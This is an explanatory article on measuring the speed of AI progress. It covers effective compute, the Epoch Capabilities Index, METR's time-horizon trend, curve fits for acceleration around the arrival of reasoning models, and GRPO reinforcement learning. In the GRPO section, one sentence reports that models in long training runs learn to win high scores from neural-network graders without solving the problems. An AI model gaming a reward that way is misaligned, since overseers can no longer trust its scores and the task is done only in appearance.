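# Changes in the Rate of AI Progress: Reasoning Models, AI-Accelerated Research and Possible Later Turning Points

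## What the rate of AI progress is and how it is measured

The rate of AI progress is how fast the abilities of the best artificial intelligence systems improve. Most of these systems are now large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and work through tasks on a computer. The models' abilities have grown since the first ones appeared, but not at a constant speed. Forecasters use "inflection point" to mean a time when progress speeds up or slows down for a sustained period. This is looser than the meaning in calculus, where an inflection point is where a curve changes the direction in which it bends.

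AI ability has no natural unit, so researchers estimate it from tests. They explain its growth by what developers put into their models. Arguments about whether AI progress has sped up therefore often depend on details of the tests or the inputs.

### What goes into a better model

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to produce a model, is the easiest input to count. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) list compute, data and algorithmic advances as the three basic factors behind progress in machine learning. Algorithms here include all the methods, from the design of the network to the training procedure. Data used to be mostly text but now also includes training tasks, such as maths problems and coding exercises that a program can mark.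 Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, train on these tasks by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards.

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, so researchers can express algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute. Effective compute is training compute times that multiplier. Suppose a laboratory trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its successor, a year later, with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using new methods that get the same result with a sixth of the compute. Measured against the first year's methods, the second model's effective compute is 6 × 4 × 10²⁵, or 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 24 times that of the first model.

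The factor of six comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's LLaMA models to measure how much capability extra compute adds, since models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. They credited algorithms with whatever improvement among the best models compute could not explain. On their central estimate, algorithms alone would have delivered about half of the yearly improvement with no increase in compute.

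Effective compute is a useful way to think about inputs, but the estimate of its growth rate is very imprecise. The LLaMA 2 family implies a fourfold algorithmic gain a year and the LLaMA 3.1 family a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50. With those extremes, effective compute in the example grows either 4-fold or 200-fold. The method also assumes that an improvement giving a sixfold gain in a small training run gives the same gain in a large one, which Ho and colleagues did not have the data to test. Because a "recipe" includes the data, the algorithmic multiplier also counts improvements in data.

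### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, and each is useful only for a while. On a very hard benchmark, weak models all score near zero. A few years or even months later, strong models all score near 100%, and their scores no longer show which is better. The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale.

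The idea comes from item response theory, Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* page explains: a family of statistical models that relate a trait nobody can observe directly to the answers people give. Imagine that one class sits an easy exam and a medium one, while another class sits the medium exam and a hard one. No pupil has taken both the easy and the hard paper, but the shared medium paper still allows an examiner to put all the pupils, and all three papers, on one line. Overlapping test results do the same for AI models and benchmarks. The formula is

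score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope α is larger when the benchmark's questions are more similar in difficulty. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. In classical item response theory, that value is the probability that a person answers one question correctly. Ho and colleagues instead use it to represent a model's average score on a whole benchmark, because question-by-question results are often unavailable.

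When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With α at 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, at three units 95% and at four units 98%. A one-unit improvement therefore adds 23 percentage points if the model starts level with the benchmark's difficulty, but only 3 if it starts three units above. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini on its medium setting has an ECI of 142. It scored 78% on a mock exam for a school maths competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. Solving the formula for α(C − D) gives about 1.3 for the first test and −1.5 for the second, so the model's capability lies between the difficulties of the two benchmarks.

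A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. The original paper's data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A score therefore has meaning only in comparison with other scores, and the difference between 130 and 150 can't be read as a 15% improvement.

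A single score for general capability also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general scores predict, and that several did worse on a benchmark that tests geography from images. The main argument for using a single score is that it still predicts most benchmark results well.

### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scale with a more familiar unit, time. The paper comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

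To establish how long tasks take people, professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity made more than 800 timed attempts at 170 tasks. Picking out the shell script from a list of four files took about 3 seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips took eight hours. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the task counts as 60 minutes long, rather than the 75 minutes an ordinary average would give.

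Each model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fitted the decline with the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as t increases, and h is the model's horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%.

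For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These two figures are enough to recover the curve. With natural logarithms, σ reaches 0.8 at 1.39, and log 59 − log 15 is 1.37, so β is very nearly 1 and the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). This gives success rates of 98% on tasks that take a person one minute, 33% on two-hour tasks, 20% on four-hour tasks and 11% on eight-hour tasks.

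METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon is not how long it can work on its own. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people when they succeed. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

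The human times also come from people who are new to the job. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a handful of real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" may therefore take someone familiar with the work much less than two hours.

A more serious limit is the choice of tasks, since nearly all come from software and neighbouring fields and have results that a program can score. Models have also outgrown the older task collections, and in May 2026 METR began to warn that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks. One of the judgment-heavy tests required models to design new evaluations of AI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue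 on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A fast-rising horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence about work that depends on judgment.

### Why steady growth is already exponential

Charts of the time horizon usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight to sixteen. Exponential growth, which means doubling at regular intervals, therefore appears as a straight line.

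In the debate about AI progress, "acceleration" means that the line on a logarithmic chart gets steeper. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. At that pace, a one-hour horizon grows to eight hours in 21 months. It gains one hour in the first seven months and four in the last seven, but this exponential growth isn't acceleration, because the doubling time is constant and the line stays straight. If the doubling time dropped to four months, the horizon would grow eightfold a year instead of 3.3-fold, and the line would steepen.

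The ECI needs no conversion because it already behaves like a logarithm. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, and when the index launched, Epoch AI equated five points with roughly one doubling of the horizon. A constant yearly gain in ECI points therefore corresponds to an exponentially growing horizon.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) argues that neither the time-horizon scale nor the ECI has units of equal size, and that the two charts are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that update was a bigger advance than all the AI progress before it, which is hard to believe. A logarithmic scale avoids this result, but the spacing of models on the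 ECI depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, and other curves can fit the data as well.

Epoch AI accepts that absolute values mean nothing but holds that relative changes in slope still indicate faster or slower progress. The objection applies to this second claim, because comparing the slopes before and after a date assumes that a point near 150 represents the same amount of progress as a point near 130. Ranking models requires no such assumption. Lewis grants that a different curve would mostly change fine detail rather than the broad shape, and worries more that benchmark designers keep adapting their tests to current models, so the tests change along with the models they measure.

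### Level jumps and slope changes

A new technique can lift the trend line or tilt it. A level jump is a one-off gain after which the old rate resumes. A slope change is a lasting new rate. Suppose an index stands at 130 and rises 6 points a year, and compare a sudden gain of 5 points with a switch to 14 points a year:

| Time since the event | Old trend | Level jump of 5 points | Slope change to 14 a year |
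|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 135 | 130 |
| 6 months | 133 | 138 | 137 |
| 1 year | 136 | 141 | 144 |
| 3 years | 148 | 153 | 172 |

After six months the two cases differ by only one point, which is hard to detect because Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single leading model often spans three to six points. After three years the difference is easy to see. A one-time jump and a faster rate can also occur together. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models starts almost five points above the line for other models in September 2024, and it rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

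The same distinction applies to the inputs. A single discovery that cuts the compute a model needs by two-thirds raises effective compute once. If researchers start making such discoveries twice as often, effective compute grows faster for as long as they keep up that pace.

### An earlier change: training compute after 2010

Training compute began growing faster when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took over the field. Sevilla and colleagues collected estimates for 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Until 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months, growing 1.5-fold a year. That was close to Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on chips doubles about every two years. From 2010, compute doubled about every 5.7 months, growing 4.3-fold a year. The data show no sudden jump in compute at the changeover, and the result hardly changes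 if deep learning is dated from 2012 instead of 2010. It is harder to say how much faster abilities improved as a result, because METR's horizon series begins only with GPT-2 in 2019.

Late 2015 looks more like a one-time jump in compute than a change in its growth rate. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and a group of later systems from large companies used around 100 times as much compute as the existing trend implied, probably because corporate budgets were bigger. Their compute then doubled about every ten months, no faster than that of ordinary systems and perhaps more slowly. The evidence for this is thin because it covers fewer than twenty systems, which Sevilla and colleagues chose by intuition and justified afterwards with a statistical threshold.

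Still, the split between ordinary systems and the largest ones helps explain why earlier estimates of growth in training compute disagreed so badly. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, writing for OpenAI, estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018. A later analysis by Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. Both analyses used few systems and assumed a single trend. A trend line that starts among ordinary systems and ends among the largest ones is too steep, while one that starts with the largest ones can look almost flat.

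## How a change in the rate is detected

Analysts disagreed about training compute because they picked different systems and allowed for different numbers of trends. Measures of ability have the same problem, with less data. METR's main series had 11 record-setting models at the start of 2026, so one or two unusual releases can move a trend line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most thorough public attempt to deal with this. It fitted eight rival curves to four measures of ability, then checked which curves best predicted the results of later models.

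### Choosing the models

Most new models aren't the best available, and a trend through all of them would mix progress at the top with the spread of cheap small models. By default, Epoch AI keeps only models that beat all earlier ones. But if every record counts equally, the recent period dominates the fit because it has so many records, and more frequent releases can look like faster progress. GPT-4 set the ECI record in March 2023 and held it for almost a year, while reasoning models set 13 records between September 2024 and June 2026.

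Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with three other versions of the data. One used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another recorded the best score available on each day, so that a year without a new record counts as a year of data. The third also used daily values but connected the records with straight lines instead of steps. The broad conclusions did not change.

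The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. The researchers built the maths index with the same kind of S-curve as the ECI, but from answers to individual questions.

### Drawing the curves

The eight candidates are listed roughly from slowest growth to fastest. In the formulas, *t* is time in years and the other letters are numbers adjusted to fit the data.

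| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | One constant rate throughout |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and the rest | A jump, a new rate, or both |
| Bent line | One line, or more joined at breakpoints | The data decide whether and when the rate changed |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
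| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ | The rate keeps rising, at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | The score curves upward exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

Because the time-horizon data are already in logarithms, the exponential curve represents faster-than-exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

A curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit past data better, even when the extra bends only follow noise. Epoch AI therefore tested the bent line with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each extra number. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of data points. A bent line needs two more numbers than a straight one, the date of the break and a second slope. With 20 models as data points, BIC favors the bent line only if it cuts the total squared error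 by more than about 26%.

### Testing the curves on later models

The stricter check is how well the curves predict later models. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared its forecasts with the models that followed. It then added the next release to the fitting data and repeated the comparison, continuing to the end of the series. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on models released within six months of each cutoff. A shorter window would hardly have tested forecasting, and a longer one would have used up too much of a short series.

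The score for each round was the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so forecasts that miss by 1, 2 and 4 points have a root mean square error of 2.6, compared with an average miss of 2.3. The researchers also dropped one model at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions, to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. They describe this as a rough guide to which curves are close to the best and don't treat it as a formal statistical test.

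On the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index, progress had clearly sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward. Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions across the three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on any one measure, several of the ever-steeper curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise rate. It also remains unclear whether the speed-up happened once and is over, as two straight lines would imply, or is still going on, as a quadratic or hyperbolic curve would.

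The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models also benefits from hindsight. Forecasters could not have made it in June 2024, because the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, appeared that September. The three measures also overlap. The ECI and the maths index both include FrontierMath and the mock maths exam, so agreement between the two indices is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated tests.

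WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Developers haven't concentrated on this restricted setting in reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI suggests as one possible reason for the steady trend. The other is that the series has only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which makes a change of slope hard to see even if there was one. The result is too weak to count for much against the other three, but it is what one would expect if the speed-up were concentrated in the skills that developers train hardest.

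### The estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index

In a separate analysis of models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted a bent line to the record ECI scores. The bend came in April 2024, when the rate rose by about 90%, from roughly 8 points a year to 15. METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. These figures measure something different from the earlier 8 and 15, so they don't revise them. The 8 and 15 are the rates for the best model of any kind before and after the break, while the 6 covers only non-reasoning models, including several released after the break. The 15 also slightly overstates the new rate, because a line that starts in April 2024 includes the jump from ordinary to reasoning models as well as the steady climb afterwards.

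The data behind the September figures show little sign that the rate has kept rising since reasoning models appeared. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, the record rose 12.4 points. It rose another 7.4 in the six months to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a pace of 15 a year. The 90% intervals extend one to two points either side of o1's score, about two for GPT-5.2 Pro and about three for Claude Fable 5, so the difference between 12.4 and 15 could easily be noise. A straight line rising 14 points a year fits the whole period well. These data cover only public models; METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks for a later change in unreleased ones.

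The rates can be checked against the time horizon using a rule of thumb from the ECI's launch, that five ECI points correspond to about one doubling of the horizon. The horizon would then double in about 130 days at 14 points a year, and in ten months at 6 points a year.

### The estimates on the time horizon

METR originally estimated that the time horizon of AI models doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks to the test, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR then tested 14 models again.

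The revised trend still has a doubling time of about seven months over the whole period from 2019, but the doubling time is 131 days (range 107 to 161) since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The four-month figure that news reports often attribute to the original chart is closer to the figure for models since 2023. The latest estimate, from METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, is 3.6 months.

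To convert a doubling time into growth per year, divide the year by the doubling time and raise 2 to that power:

growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months).

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a year contains 12 ÷ 3.6, or 3.33, doublings, and 2^3.33 is about 10. A one-hour horizon would become ten hours after one year and a hundred hours after two. The same sum for each estimate gives:

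| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The drop from 17-fold to 10-fold in the last two rows can't show a slowdown, because METR had changed the tasks again, and changing the tasks makes a large difference. METR's estimate of growth since 2024 rose from 10-fold (a doubling time of 109 days) to 17-fold just because it moved to the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and tested a slightly different set of models.

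The new tasks made the old models look worse and some recent ones look better. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and that this changed the slope of the trend.

The acceleration doesn't depend on the revision. With the original tasks alone, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. But an analyst who tries several starting dates will tend to report the one with the most striking slope, and the period since 2024 contains few record-setting models. METR gives no range for the 89-day figure. The safest reading is that horizons have doubled about every three to five months in recent years, down from about every seven months over the longer period.

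### Why some fits date the change before the first reasoning model

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. If reasoning models caused the acceleration, a break in April is five months early.

Much of the gap may come from the shape of the fitted line. In the usual bent-line fit, the two halves have to meet at the breakpoint, so the fit can't represent a sudden jump. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the reasoning line starts almost five points above the other line in September 2024. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the other rises 6, so they converge by 8 points for each year back in time and cross about 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024. The corner falls there because the fit has to turn a sudden gain into a gradual one, not necessarily because anything happened in February. Scores from that spring and summer would move the corner somewhat later,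 so a jump in September could be expected to produce an estimate of about April.

One data point may also have moved the estimated break earlier. The data published with Epoch AI's April 2024 estimate include a single entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024 and scored at 132.3. The data from September 2026 list two versions separately, a May 2024 model at 127.2 and a September 2024 model at 132.7. If the earlier fit used the single entry, it placed about five points of progress in May that came in September.

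Still, progress may really have sped up before o1. Ordinary models were already improving quickly that spring. The record rose from 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus at the end of February to 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, a pace of about 11 points a year. Epoch AI warns that "reasoning model" is not a clean category. In the same few months that models began to write out their reasoning, developers were also using more reinforcement learning after the initial training and letting models use more computation when answering. Some of these changes could have helped ordinary models first.

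Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its time. The best non-reasoning score rose about 7 points in the year to March 2023, less than 1 in the following year, and about 11 in the year after that, an average of about 6 points a year. The rapid rise in 2024 may have been other developers catching up with the old trend after a flat year. The scores are too imprecise to confirm or rule this out, because the 90% intervals for GPT-4 (121 to 130) and Claude 3 Opus (122 to 129) overlap almost entirely.

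September 2024 remains the most likely date for the main change, and the October break in METR's series supports it. But the data aren't precise enough to date the change to within six months, so an April estimate is poor evidence against reasoning models being the cause.

### Whether the scales can support these comparisons

All of these estimates compare slopes at different parts of a scale, so they are open to Lewis's objection that the units may not be equal. But for unequal units to account for the whole rise from 6 ECI points a year to 14, a point near the top of the scale would have to represent less than half as much progress as one near the bottom, which is possible but would be a large distortion.

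Detecting the jump in September 2024 requires no such assumption, because ranking the models is enough to show it. GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model of its time, came out ten weeks after o1 but scored 137.6 against o1's 142.7, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. Rankings can't confirm the steeper slope that followed, so the evidence for a lasting change in the rate is weaker than the evidence for a one-off gain.

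The time horizon has a similar problem. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption. It uses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate the shape of a single curve, shared by all the models, that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

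Leading models crossed the flat stretch just as the trend seems to have steepened. In Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in early 2025. The apparent acceleration could therefore come from a run of easy doublings.

Nguyen and Fithian weaken that conclusion with another calculation, an ability score for each model that isn't expressed in human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the horizons from the standard straight-line fit, and closer to them than the horizons from their own improved method. The straight-line fit ignores the flat stretch, so in practice it measures something like general ability on the tasks but expresses it in slightly wrong numbers of minutes. The trend in the chart still holds, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that it is exponential, but they warn that longer tasks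 could bring new flat or steep stretches, which a straight-line fit wouldn't detect.

The choice of what to plot also decides how dramatic the trend looks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple model in which a task consists of *n* independent steps and the AI fails each step with probability ε. The chance of completing the whole task is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 50% and solving for *n* gives

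n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε.

With a 1% error rate the horizon is 69 steps. With 0.5% it is 138, and with 0.1% it is 693. A tenfold longer horizon can thus come from raising reliability on each step from 99% to 99.9%. The same improvement looks explosive when plotted as horizons and gradual when plotted as success per step, which approaches 100%. Both plots are accurate, but neither shows how much more useful the AI has become. A shorter doubling time still means, in this model, that the error rate is halving more often.

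### How errors in the human times matter

The human times are the other weak point. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more. The other 26 times are estimates, and recent models are measured mostly against these long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, along with the failed human attempts that METR's averages leave out. Counting the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

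The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because if all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the slope on a logarithmic chart stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would finish them faster than a typical expert. Recent models' horizons would then be understated, and the true trend would be steeper. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

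By early 2026 the strongest models could complete nearly all the tasks, and small choices in the analysis began to affect the estimates more. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so it changed the slope of the trend as well as its level.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, and her forecast already looked too low. But the 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

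### METR's November 2026 update and tasks that need judgment

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week. Most of the human times are again estimates. Combining this result with Opus 4.6's 12 hours would not give a reliable growth rate, because METR changed the tasks between the two measurements.

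The update also includes an attempt to measure work that a program can't grade. METR's staff accepted none of the models' work on designing new evaluations, but Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". On another task, scoring philosophical arguments, models did worse than people.

These results show that models do worse on work that requires judgment than on work that can be checked, but they don't show how fast the gap is closing, because there are few such judgment tasks and a change from one verbal grade to another can't be converted into a doubling time. "Hard-to-verify or judgment-laden tasks are much harder to study", said Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't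 surprised that models fell short on them.

METR's software trend is only limited evidence about general computer use, where the time a task takes a person is a much weaker guide to its difficulty for AI agents than it is in software. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on ordinary computer software, compares the two. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76% were hard for the agents, meaning that the agents' average score was below 30%. But so were 44% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour. The agents failed at short, routine tasks when these required close attention to the screen or precise timing.

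High scores on the ECI don't guarantee satisfactory office work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The writer Ramez Naam makes the sharpest criticism of the charts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data from OpenAI and Google about tasks given to models inside the companies. The horizon on this work at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from the same models' ECI scores were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, which would mean that the trend on real work has a lower slope as well as a lower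 starting point.

Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself. Naam converted the benchmark figures from ECI scores rather than using horizons that METR measured, and some real assignments can't be completed as written. If more than a fifth of assignments at every length are impossible, no model can reach an 80% success rate at any length. The slower growth is harder to dismiss, but the data cover only four months at one company, a shorter series than Epoch AI would accept for fitting a curve.

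## How reasoning models changed the rate

AI progress sped up around September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Reinforcement learning made these models better at solving problems than earlier ones, and long chains of written reasoning let them use more inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. The two gains are hard to separate because the training also taught the models to make good use of long chains.

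### Training on tasks that a program can check

Training starts from a pretrained model, or base model, which has learned only to predict text. It can solve some maths problems, but unreliably. Reinforcement learning makes its successes more frequent by repeating a loop:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program scores each attempt. It compares a maths answer with the correct one, or runs code against a set of tests.
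3. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that attempts that beat the average become more likely and the others less likely. The adjusted model then moves on to new problems.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe such a loop in detail in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without an intermediate stage of imitating human-written solutions. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The reward depended on the final answer and on whether the model kept its reasoning separate from that answer, but not on the quality of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues chose not to use another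 neural network as the grader, because in long training runs models find ways to get high scores from such graders without solving the problem.

The comparison with the group gives the method its name, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If a model makes G attempts at a problem and they earn rewards r₁ to r_G, attempt i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) ÷ std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model makes four attempts and only the first is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433.

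| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The algorithm makes the first attempt more likely and the other three less likely. If three of the four answers were right, each success would get a score of only 0.58 and the single failure −1.73. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a routine one. The full formula also limits how much one update can change the model, and penalises drift from a reference copy.

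When all four attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). The same happens when all four succeed, so the useful problems are those the model solves only some of the time.

GRPO rewards a successful attempt as a whole, including any bad steps in it, so it isn't obvious why training should favour sound reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) offers an explanation. Suppose 30% of attempts reason correctly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest reach it 20% of the time by luck. The average reward is then 0.41. Sound attempts score 0.49 above this on average and unsound ones 0.21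 below it, so training over many problems makes unsound reasoning less common. The argument assumes only that sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning, which is safe for most maths but weaker for tasks with few possible answers.

### What a longer chain of reasoning adds

A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a fixed number of layers to compute each one. It can't complete a calculation in a single pass if the calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, but it can write down an intermediate result and continue from there. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) formalizes this. The model gains little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, but becomes substantially more capable on problems that must be solved in order if the number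 grows in proportion to the length. Such theory explains the mechanism better than it predicts where a given model will fail. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) notes that one well-known bound of this kind applies only to astronomically long inputs.

A long chain also leaves room to check a result and start again, provided the model has learned to do so.

The other way to spend inference compute is to sample many separate attempts and choose among them, for instance by taking the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the most common answer will almost always be right given enough attempts. But if one wrong answer instead comes up 40% of the time, adding attempts makes that answer more likely to be chosen. Separate attempts also can't build on one another.

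Sampling works much better when a program can pick out the correct attempt. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that a model built from o1 scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with the permitted 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. But hard problems require many more attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time needs 69 attempts for an even chance of solving it, and at 0.1% it needs 693. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the resulting plateau, where each further problem often takes exponentially more compute once the easy ones are solved.

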